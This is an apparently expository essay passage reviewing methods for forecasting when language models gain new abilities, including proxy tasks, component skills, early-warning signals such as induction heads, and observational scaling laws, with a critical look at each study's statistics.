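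Part of that accuracy may come from using another model's scores to adjust the conversion curve. Xu and colleagues used scores from Qwen2-72B, a published model that is almost the same size as their target and has similar scores on most of the benchmarks. A developer catching up with existing models can do this, but no comparable scores exist for an ability that no model has yet.

It is also unclear whether the target model's results affected how the questions were sorted. The researchers say they left those results out, but an appendix describes nine pass rates per question, while the main text mentions eight smaller models. If the ninth pass rate came from the target model, the sorting would partly depend on the results being forecast.

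The same groups gave less accurate forecasts for a mixture-of-experts model, a different design that activates only some of its parameters for each token. The average error doubled to 3.11 points, and the largest error was 8.11. The single exponential curve had an average error of 3.95. How hard a question is seems to carry over only partly between designs.

The groups exclude questions that every small model failed in all 100 attempts. Xu and colleagues say they can't estimate when such questions will become solvable. Using the conversion curve in effect assumes that these questions will keep the same relationship to the easier ones as before. That assumption may work for a few questions in a large benchmark, but it helps little when they make up the whole target test.

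Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, come closer to predicting hard questions from easy ones. They borrow item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d* × (θ − *z*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *z* is the question's difficulty, and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *d* is 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 2. If its ability rises to 1, the chances become 88% and 27%. A forecaster who knows both difficulties can work out the model's ability from its performance on the easy question and use that to forecast its performance on the hard one.

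Truong and colleagues tested whether results on a benchmark's easy questions can predict results on its hard ones. They used 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They split each of ten benchmarks into an easy and a hard part, estimated each model's ability from the easy part alone, and reproduced the curve of scores on the hard part with low average error. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge.

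However, the models did not have to reach a new level of ability. Truong and colleagues had sorted the questions using all the saved copies, and had already measured the hard questions' difficulty on other models of up to the same size. The result shows that a developer can use easy questions to predict how a model trained on new data will do on hard questions that comparable models have attempted. It doesn't show that a developer can predict when a model will first solve hard questions. For this reason, the researchers limit the method to established benchmarks.

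Their approach also depends on questions differing in difficulty. When they used it to predict which training data would give the best large model, they found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, where they estimated that nearly all questions were about equally hard.

### When performance on easy questions falls

Truong and colleagues found that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation, and in their equation a more able model does better on every ordinary question, so the equation can't produce the curves that Wu and Lo observed. Xu and colleagues' method also discards groups whose accuracy falls, and they report that pass rates on most questions rise with model size. The disagreement may come from the choice of tests. Wu and Lo picked tasks with flat overall scores and measured the probability of the right choice, while many of Xu and colleagues' benchmarks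 require a written answer, so models are less likely to be drawn to a tempting wrong option.

When performance on a proxy falls, the cause may be the prompt. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. Its experiments traced this to the prompts rather than to a missing ability. A forecaster who sees scores on easy questions fall can easily test for this by changing the instructions.

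Chance in training is harder to rule out. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes experiments on small models trained from different random starting points. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew wider. Among runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, performance improved throughout. The average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the middle sizes. Developers usually train a large language model only once, so they can't tell whether a poor score is due to the model's size or bad luck.

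Performance on an easy version of a task can therefore fall shortly before performance on the whole task rises, and a forecaster who takes the fall as proof that progress has stopped may miss the rise. But a fall doesn't reliably predict emergence either. Wu and Lo studied tasks on which performance had already risen sharply, so their results can't show how often performance on easy questions falls without a later rise on the whole task.

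## Component skills and the skills built from them

A forecaster can split the target task into parts and use those as proxies, rather than sorting a benchmark's questions by difficulty, which doesn't show what makes the hard ones hard. A component task tests one part, and a composite task chains several together. For example, turning *run* into *RUNNING* combines two components, forming the *-ing* word and writing it in capitals. If models master the components well before the composite, the forecaster gets early warning that the composite ability may be coming.

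### Why a composite skill can appear suddenly

When a task needs several skills at once, a model that lacks one of them fails however good it is at the others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in small image generators that drew a circle or triangle, large or small, in red or blue. The training pictures showed large red circles and shapes that differed from them in one property. They then asked the models for combinations they had never seen, including a small blue triangle, which was the furthest from the training pictures.

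The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it made almost everything red until about the tenth. It quite suddenly began drawing the small blue triangle correctly, but only around the fortieth pass. The invented scores below show why. Multiplying the scores for the three skills gives the chance of a fully correct picture, just as the independent-digit formula does with digits.

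| Stage of training | Shape right | Size right | Color right | Average of the three | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 38% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 60% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 18% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The average rises throughout, while the composite score stays low for three stages and then jumps. Almost all of the jump comes from color, because shape and size have little room left to improve. A forecaster who tracked only shape would have expected success far too early. Color is the most useful proxy, but its score is nearly flat until the last stage, so the forecaster would still have to predict a sudden jump, only on a smaller task.

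The experiment could not have refuted the product rule, because Okawa and colleagues built it into their score. They graded each picture by multiplying three classifiers' estimated probabilities that the shape, size and color were right. They did find that one component, the color the model had seen least often in training, held the others back.

Component scores still set limits on the composite score when failures are not independent. Suppose a model gets each of three skills right 90% of the time, and each works as well in combination as alone. The model will then get all three right between 70% and 90% of the time. Multiplying the three scores, which assumes independence, gives 73%. If each skill succeeds only half the time, the limits are 0% and 50%, which are too far apart to be much use.

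Okawa and colleagues also used a simple model to estimate how far a composite should lag behind its parts. At every training step, a network has the same chance *p* of learning each of *n* skills. It learns them independently and never forgets one. The chance that it has learned all of them by step *t* is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance of learning a given skill at each step, is 1%, the chance of having learned a single skill reaches 50% after about 69 steps. The chance of having learned every skill in a set reaches 50% after about 157 steps for three skills, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a task with a hundred components should take less than twice as long to learn as one with ten. The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models.

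Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also conclude that combinations follow soon after single skills, but they don't use a product rule. They assume that understanding a passage requires a few skills drawn at random from a very long list, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the passage track the avoidable part of its pretraining loss, which excludes the inherent unpredictability of language. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves that part. They prove that a model scaled up this way is at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller model was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in both extends the guarantee to groups of four.

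Each step trains ten times the parameters on ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computation. The result is a lower bound, so real models may combine skills sooner. It also covers most combinations but doesn't identify which ones. Arora and Goyal's proof doesn't rely on a list of skills, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when models will manage a particular combination.

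### Choosing the components

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak compares a chain of reasoning to tossing several coins that must all land heads. He points out that we may not know how to split many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before a model has solved them.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, may require fluency with numbers, planning over several steps and understanding of the wording. When a model's scores on GSM8K stall, researchers can't tell which of these skills the model lacks.

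MMLU questions seem to test knowledge of subjects such as law, history and physics, but a model must also answer in the required multiple-choice format, a component skill that few people would think to list. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites evidence that the sudden rises in MMLU scores come from learning this format. A forecaster who tested each subject separately with open-ended questions would have missed the skill that determined when scores rose.

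A forecast that multiplies the success rates of component skills will be too high if it leaves out a skill the task requires. If the model succeeds at the missing skill a tenth of the time, the forecast is ten times too high. Including a skill the model doesn't need makes the forecast too low. This may happen when a person solves a problem in three steps but the model finds a route that avoids one of them.

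A model may also do well on every proxy task the forecaster tests and still fail at the target task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. Single-layer networks added numbers of the training lengths perfectly but failed on the longer ones at every width tested. Some three-layer networks succeeded on the longer sums. A forecaster who tracked only wider single-layer networks would have seen perfect proxy scores but never the target ability.

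### Skills that work alone but not together

The limits on composite scores assume that a skill works as well in combination as it does alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this assumption. The researchers taught each language model new skills without changing the model itself, using soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed before the question. One skill shifts a string of digits one place to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits in pairs, turning that result into 66747328.

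When a model applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other skill in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%, depending on the model and type of task. When the researchers put both skills in one prompt, average accuracy never exceeded 7.6%. On a second type of task, editing records, they counted only pairs of skills that each scored at least 90% alone. If each skill worked as well in combination as it did alone, these pairs should succeed at least 80% of the time. The three models averaged 7.6%, 1.1% and 2.0% on these pairs.

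Whether skills worked together depended on which ones the researchers had trained side by side. The digit skills usually combined well with operations the model already knew that had appeared beside them in training. In two models, the researchers retrained skills alongside particular partners and got median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement worked at least 90% of the time on its own. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from a component's score whether it would work with the others.

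These researchers added skills to a finished model one at a time. Ordinary training lets a model adjust all its skills to one another, so the failures may be much rarer there. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a less extreme case in two small Qwen models trained to reason from remembered facts and from facts in the prompt. As both skills improved, the models became able "to some extent" to answer questions that needed both skills.

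Training data can also tie skills together in the wrong way. In one experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on pictures that varied several properties at once, and it then drew triangles when asked for certain circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes erased skills the model already had.

A score of zero on a composite task can also rise quickly once a model has learned the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which Yuan and colleagues trained models on two functions, *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, could then help the models learn the combination. Good component scores may therefore be better evidence of what a model could do after more training, or when allowed to write down intermediate results,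 than of what it can do in a single step now.

### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that different models learn skills in much the same order during ordinary pretraining, with composites after their parts. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, capitalising a letter, forming a plural and translating a word. They added 38 composites that chain such operations, such as translating *hola* into English and reversing the letters to get *olleh*. They ran all 91 tasks on saved copies of openly available models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and scored the answers by exact match.

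With the threshold for emergence set at 80% accuracy, the order in which skills emerged had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, simple string operations early, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The average covers 45 pairs, which requires ten models, but Liu and colleagues describe only nine because their correlation table includes an extra Pythia model. With nine models and a 50% threshold, the average was 0.86, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

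Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the suite contains many pairs of tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, such as copying a string and multistep arithmetic. Tasks that never emerged are also grouped together at the end of the order, so if two models fail the same hard tasks, their orders automatically match on those tasks.

The agreement also depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. Under this rule, a weak model whose best score is 10% passes at 5%, when it still can't do the task in any useful sense, while a stronger model needs a much higher score to pass.

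Composites usually emerged no earlier than their components, but how often is unclear. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 cases kept this order. In 19 "weak inversions" the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three "strong inversions" it emerged before both. But they don't define a case, and the total of 76 is hard to explain, since there were only 38 composites and checking each one in all nine models would give 342 cases. At face value, the expected order failed in 29% of cases.

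Even the 54 cases don't all give a forecaster advance warning, because a composite that first passed the threshold in the same saved copy as its components still counts as keeping the order. The researchers used only about 20 saved copies of each model, so skills that emerged billions of tokens apart could seem simultaneous.

All three strong inversions involved taking a first letter, possibly because these composites were easier than their parts suggest. For example, one task asks for the first letter of the Spanish translation of an English word. A model could correctly answer *h* for *hello* (*hola* in Spanish) by copying the first letter of the English word, without knowing the translation. A model might also know how a translation begins without being able to spell the rest.

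A stable order could help developers check whether a model in training is ahead of or behind earlier ones, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show when a later skill will appear. If translation usually comes before translation with the letters reversed, a forecaster who sees the first still doesn't know whether the second will appear at the next saved copy or never. In these experiments, composites that included reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training.

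### Predicting a composite's learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a composite's score would change throughout training. They used function vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a model's internal activity on a task. To make one, they recorded the activity just before the model answered each prompt and averaged it over the prompts the model got right. They expected tasks with similar vectors to have similar learning curves.

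The method predicted a held-out composite's score at a given training step by combining the scores of other tasks at the same step. Tasks with vectors more similar to the composite's had more influence. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the two most similar tasks score 60% and 40%. If the first gets three times the weight of the second, the prediction is 55%. The actual weights came from a regression.

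The researchers tested this on 26 composites. The average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves, which measures how well their shapes match, averaged between 0.68 and 0.84. One of the best predictions was for translating French words into English and capitalising them, where the error for a seven-billion-parameter model was under two points.

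They then repeated the predictions using only simple tasks. The error rose in every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points, from about 11 to 24. The match between the shapes of the predicted and actual curves worsened less, and in two of the nine models it improved slightly. The simple tasks apparently predicted fairly well when a composite would improve, but poorly how high it would score. Other composites help predict the score because they share the difficulty of chaining steps together, which Liu and colleagues call a composition bottleneck. Forecasters who use components as proxies should therefore add some easier composites that models can already do.

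These predictions don't forecast future scores, because predicting a score at one point in training requires the other tasks' scores from the same point. The function vectors also come from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can't be used for an ability that no model has yet. The researchers left out tasks whose scores barely changed during training, mostly ones that reversed a word. On those tasks, good component scores could have led to a false alarm.

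### The same ability at different times, or never

Two training runs can differ even when they use the same design and data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values. In one test, the model saw a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and had to predict the next one. For each run, the researchers looked for the first saved copy of the model that ranked the right answer highest.

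At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to continue the sequence, and the others learned at widely varying points in training. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Three other tests, including pattern completion, gave similar results. The probability a model assigned to the right answer also stayed very low and then jumped, so finer scoring would have given little warning.

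Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful copy of a model and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, which gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability. Continuing the number sequence required at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy.

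These were simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports a similar split on MMLU in somewhat larger models. The researchers reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above that level.

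This limits what a proxy measured on earlier models can predict. Two new runs of the same size, design and data would get the same forecast, even if one learns the ability and the other doesn't. At best, the forecaster can give a range of dates and a probability, such as a 70% chance that a run of this size will learn the ability.

Forecasters are usually interested in an ability that is just about to appear, which is when training runs are most likely to differ by chance. Chance may matter little once models are large enough that every run succeeds. A measurement from within the new run could predict the ability better than earlier models' scores, because it would already reflect the effects of chance on that run.

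### Using an earlier component as an alarm

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for a signal that could forecast the emergence of induction heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains *Ann Lee* and later *Ann* again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict *Lee* next. Induction heads rely on an earlier component, the previous-token head, which adds information to each token about the one before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed the first *Ann* and copy it.

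The paper is a preprint by a single author, Howe, who lists no affiliation, and it appears not to have been peer reviewed. Howe used one consumer graphics card to train small transformers, mostly with two layers, on artificial languages. Howe recorded predictions before running the experiments, but in a public code repository rather than an independent registry. The results are more useful as a demonstration of how to test an early warning than as evidence about large models.

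In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the model could copy repeated text. That lead was about 15% of the training needed to reach the ability. Runs that formed the head earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. In these runs, the head was also a better predictor than the models' early, partial success at copying, which had a rank correlation of only −0.03 with when they learned to copy.

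Most studies of such signals can't show how often the signals raise false alarms, because the models nearly always gain the target ability. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small models on tasks such as sorting and multiplication and measured how many dimensions their internal activity used. This number collapsed and then recovered. On the harder tasks, the collapse always came before the model learned the skill. But models learned the skill in 142 of 144 cases, which left almost no opportunity for a false alarm. The collapse also came within about the first 1,000 training steps whatever the task, so it would have preceded any skill that took thousands of steps to learn.

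Howe dealt with this problem by training models that could not learn the target. In ten of these blocked runs, the language contained no repetition, so an induction head would have been useless. In five others, the network had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. The previous-token head did not form in any of the ten runs without repetition, so it gave no false alarms in them.

That result was less reassuring than it looked, because in this simple language the head was useful only as part of induction. Howe therefore designed a second language to trigger false alarms. In it, attending to the previous token helped the model predict the next one even when nothing repeated. In ten blocked runs with this language, the head formed and triggered a false alarm every time.

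A combined signal solved the problem by raising an alarm only when the previous-token head had formed and the model was beginning to copy repeated text.

| Alarm | False alarms in the simple language | False alarms in the trap language |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and early copying | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On ten runs in the trap language that did learn to copy, the combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and ranked all ten in the right order. But these samples are small. A signal with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would still have about a 6% chance of giving no false alarms in ten runs. Howe reports no false alarms from a suitable signal in a total of 33 blocked runs, which makes a rate above about 9% unlikely for runs of this kind.

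The timing rule was harder to transfer. Adding 975 steps to the alarm step worked in two new settings, but halving the learning rate or the amount of data per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a range, predicting that the ability would arrive at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. This was right for all five runs in a further test. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the range is about 1,400 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps within which all 30 original runs learned to copy. The rule is useful mainly in new settings, where the timings from earlier runs no longer apply.

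Howe acknowledges two obstacles to using this method on the largest models. Researchers already knew which component comes before induction heads, but they don't know this for most of the abilities that worry them. Developers of the largest models also have no blocked runs for comparison. They could create some by removing the training data that an ability depends on, but each would require another training run.

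## Tool use predicted from other benchmarks

A forecaster who can't list the components of a task can still look for benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with scores on that task. These proxies don't have to resemble the task, because they are chosen for their correlation with it across existing models. Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues used this approach to forecast tool use, a model's ability to work with outside software such as calculators and web browsers. One of their proxies is a test of filling in missing Chinese idioms.

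The work exists in two versions. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* tests the method on five models. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, a paper by Zhang, Yan and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, tests the same method on twelve.

### Choosing the proxies

Both versions measure tool use mainly with T-Eval, a benchmark that tests the separate steps of using a tool. Newly trained models have almost no skill at this, so the researchers fine-tune each model before testing it. The proxies must therefore predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning.

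The researchers started with 42 candidate benchmarks covering exams, language, general knowledge, reading and reasoning. They compared each candidate with T-Eval across 17 chat models and the base models behind them. To measure relevance, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two benchmarks put each pair of models in the same order:

relevance = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

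Seventeen models make 136 pairs. If a candidate ranks 102 of them in the same order as T-Eval and 34 in the opposite order, its relevance is 0.5. The researchers preferred this measure to two other correlations because its list of the ten most relevant candidates generally changed least when they recalculated it from random subsets of the models. Even so, the lists from two subsets of ten models shared only about half their candidates, while two lists picked at random would share about a quarter.

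A relevant benchmark may still be useless early in training if its scores are mostly noise. To measure robustness, the researchers trained eight small models, five on different collections of text and three on the same collection in different random orders:

robustness = variance across different data / variance across repeated runs on the same data

A high ratio means that scores depend more on the training data than on chance. Programming and mathematics tests such as HumanEval and GSM8K were among the most relevant candidates, but their scores were unstable in early models. The researchers chose six multiple-choice tests. The last column of the table gives the ratio calculated from the eight models' scores in the 2024 version.

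| Proxy | What the model does | Robustness reported | Robustness from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | answers questions about Chinese texts | 57 | 60 |
| CHID | fills in Chinese idioms | 51 | 50 |
| CMMLU | answers Chinese exam questions | 11 | 11 |
| RTE | judges whether one English sentence follows from another | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| CMNLI | does the same in Chinese | 2.9 | 67 |
| OCNLI | does the same in Chinese, with other sentences | 0.9 | 31 |

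The ratios for CMNLI and OCNLI appear to be mistakes. The AAAI paper treats these two as the least reliable proxies, but CMNLI is the most robust of the six according to the published scores. Even a correct ratio is a rough estimate when it compares a group of five models with a group of three. If data and chance affected a test's scores equally, and the scores were normally distributed, the ratio would exceed 4.9 about 18% of the time.

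The method discards candidates below a chosen threshold of relevance or robustness and weights the rest:

weight = relevance × *f*(robustness), divided by the sum of this product over all the proxies

Here *f* is a function such as 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × robustness)), which stops an extreme ratio from dominating. With *k* = 1, a ratio of 4.9 becomes 0.993 and a ratio of 57 becomes almost exactly 1, so differences in relevance determine most of the weighting. If two proxies have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 and both are robust, they get weights of 60% and 40%. A model that scores 50% on the first and 30% on the second gets a combined proxy score of 42%.

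### Predicted and actual rankings

The researchers rank the five models in the 2024 version by combined proxy score and use that ranking as the forecast. They then count how many pairs of models are in the opposite order on T-Eval.

| Training | Text seen, in tokens | Proxy score | T-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse data, learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 3.6 trillion | 47.91 | 23.86 |
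| Diverse data, ordinary learning rate | 3.6 trillion | 47.69 | 22.76 |
| Strictly filtered data | 0.5 trillion | 45.40 | 17.43 |
| Diverse data | 0.5 trillion | 45.57 | 17.02 |
| Data chosen for low perplexity | 0.5 trillion | 45.01 | 15.47 |

The proxies ranked nine of the ten pairs correctly, while the models' own perplexity ranked six correctly. But six of the ten pairs compare a model with one trained on seven times as much text, which almost any sensible measure should get right. The proxies got three of the four closer pairs right, and random ordering would do at least as well about a third of the time. The researchers also tried two other ways of combining chat and base models' scores, which got two and four pairs wrong, so the published result is the best of three attempts.

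The AAAI paper has a better design. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on three selections of data, each with two learning-rate schedules. That gives six models of each size, or 15 pairs per size. They also added a second target, CIBench, which tests how well a model uses a code interpreter, but the proxy weights still came from T-Eval. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs the proxies ranked in the wrong order at each stage of training.

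| Tokens seen | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (end) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The table understates the early results because it counts ties as reversals. The two schedules did not diverge until 2.6 trillion tokens, so before then three pairs in every column have identical proxy scores. Excluding those ties, the proxies at 0.5 trillion tokens ranked 10 of 12 pairs correctly on T-Eval for the smaller size and all 12 for the larger. They identified the best and worst selections of data after a seventh of the training.

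The final row looks stronger but is less of a forecast, because the researchers measured those proxies at the end of training, just before fine-tuning. They also used that row to compare their method with others. On T-Eval, ranking by perplexity reversed six pairs at the smaller size and eight at the larger, while ranking by a plain average of the proxy scores reversed six and five, respectively.

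The evidence from early training consists of two correct orderings of three data selections, one at each model size. Random guessing would get both right one time in 36. The second version is also not independent of the first, because it includes the same five models from 2024 with the same proxy scores. It gives their size as 1.8 billion parameters, which suggests that the "18-billion" in the earlier version is a misprint.

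The proxy scores also differ very little. The three models that saw the same text in different orders averaged 33.6, 33.7 and 34.3 on the six tests, a spread of 0.7 points. That is half the 1.4-point spread among the six finished 1.8-billion-parameter models, two of which differ by only 0.03. This variation may be smaller in longer runs, but Zhang and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they couldn't check.

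Several of the proxies may have added little but noise. In the 2024 version's results, the two fully trained models scored near chance on CMMLU (about 25%) and CMNLI (about 33%). On RTE, which has two possible answers, the better tool user scored 49.1% and the worse one 53.4%. The better tool user scored clearly higher only on C3 and CHID.

### How chance can select a proxy

Testing many candidates on a few models will produce some correlations by luck. With 17 models, a candidate unrelated to tool use has about a 5% chance of a Kendall correlation above 0.3. If all 42 candidates were unrelated to tool use, about two would be expected to exceed 0.3, and if they were also independent of one another, the chance of at least one doing so would be 88%. The highest correlation would typically be about 0.4.

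The highest correlations in the AAAI paper were about 0.7, which chance would very rarely produce with 17 independent models. But the 17 models come from seven families, including five models descended from Meta's Llama and three Qwen models, and members of a family share much of their design and training data. If each family counted as one independent observation, at least one of 42 benchmarks unrelated to tool use would reach 0.7 by chance almost half the time. The true risk lies between these two cases. It is also lower than calculated because many of the benchmarks overlap, so the 42 candidates amount to fewer than 42 separate chances.

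Holding out a whole model family would help distinguish a real link between the proxies and tool use from luck. A forecaster could choose and weight the proxies without any Qwen models, check whether they rank the Qwen models correctly, and then repeat this for each family. Holding out single models is a weaker test, because if Llama 2 13B is missing but the 7B and 70B versions remain, the forecaster has already seen most of what makes that family unusual.

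Zhang and colleagues' twelve new models provide part of this check, since none of them influenced the choice of proxies. But the small models used to measure robustness have the Qwen design, and the 2024 version describes the main models as Qwen models too. The results therefore don't show whether the same six proxies would correctly rank models from another developer.

### When general ability raises both scores

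Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because more capable models do better at almost everything. If model size has a correlation of 0.8 with tool-use scores and 0.7 with idiom-test scores, and nothing else connects the two sets of scores, they will still have a correlation of 0.56. In that case, training a model on more idioms would not improve its tool use.

In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) measured how much of this overlap comes from model size. Across 4,395 models, the average rank correlation between 19 BBH tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The remaining correlation could reflect skills that the tasks share. It could also reflect other general advantages,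 such as better training data, because size explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

A proxy that only tracks general ability will keep working if future models improve across the board. It will fail when a developer improves one skill separately, for example by training heavily on function calls or exam questions. It may also fail to separate models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues picked their proxies using models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, so size could have produced much of the correlation. But they then succeeded in ranking models of equal size, which is some evidence of a link beyond size.

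### General ability as the proxy

Some forecasters use general ability as the proxy. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

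To forecast a target task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the three combinations, *S*₁ to *S*₃:

target score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃)))

Within a model family, the combinations rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so a single curve against computation fits them badly. Forecasters can put dozens of models from different developers on one curve by plotting results against ability instead of computation. A rise that looks like a jump with five models may then turn out to be steep but smooth.

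Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, these forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training computation. Data from models that scored only slightly above guessing were often enough to predict where scores would rise. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions remained accurate, which is good evidence that they had not tuned the method to models they already knew.

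There is less evidence on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other. Their forecasts were accurate but were tested on only three scores. In all these tests, they held out stronger models rather than whole model families.

Kearns found that the first combination is largely a proxy for model size, though it predicted more than size alone. When Kearns left out each of the 19 BBH tasks in turn and predicted scores on it, the average test error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using Ruan and colleagues' method. Kearns's own method, which separates size from ability, had an average error of 1.16, but its advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant.

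### Forecasting SWE-bench Verified

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used models' general ability to forecast scores by date on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix by editing code. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Almost every leading model has a public Elo rating, but developers often keep secret how much computation they use for training.

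They made the forecast in two steps:

Elo = *c* × release date + *d*

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* × Elo + *f*)))

They fitted the first equation only to models that were the best at their release, because they wanted to know what the leading model would achieve. They fitted the second to all models. In backtests with 38 models on six ordinary benchmarks, the forecasts for leading models had an average error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting directly from the release date. Using the first principal component instead of Elo reduced the error to 8.2 points, but fewer leading models had the necessary scores. Some of these backtests looked two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the following year would be.

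The main forecast, from February 2025, had two versions because results depended so much on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public setup known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the leading model would score 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation (55% and 85% elsewhere in the paper). With high elicitation, they expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

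Anthropic's figures from late 2025 are a fair comparison. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported 77.2% using only a command line and a file-editing tool, and 82.0% when the model made several attempts and a scoring system chose one. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reported 80.9%. The high forecast was therefore about five points too high and the low forecast more than 20 points too low.

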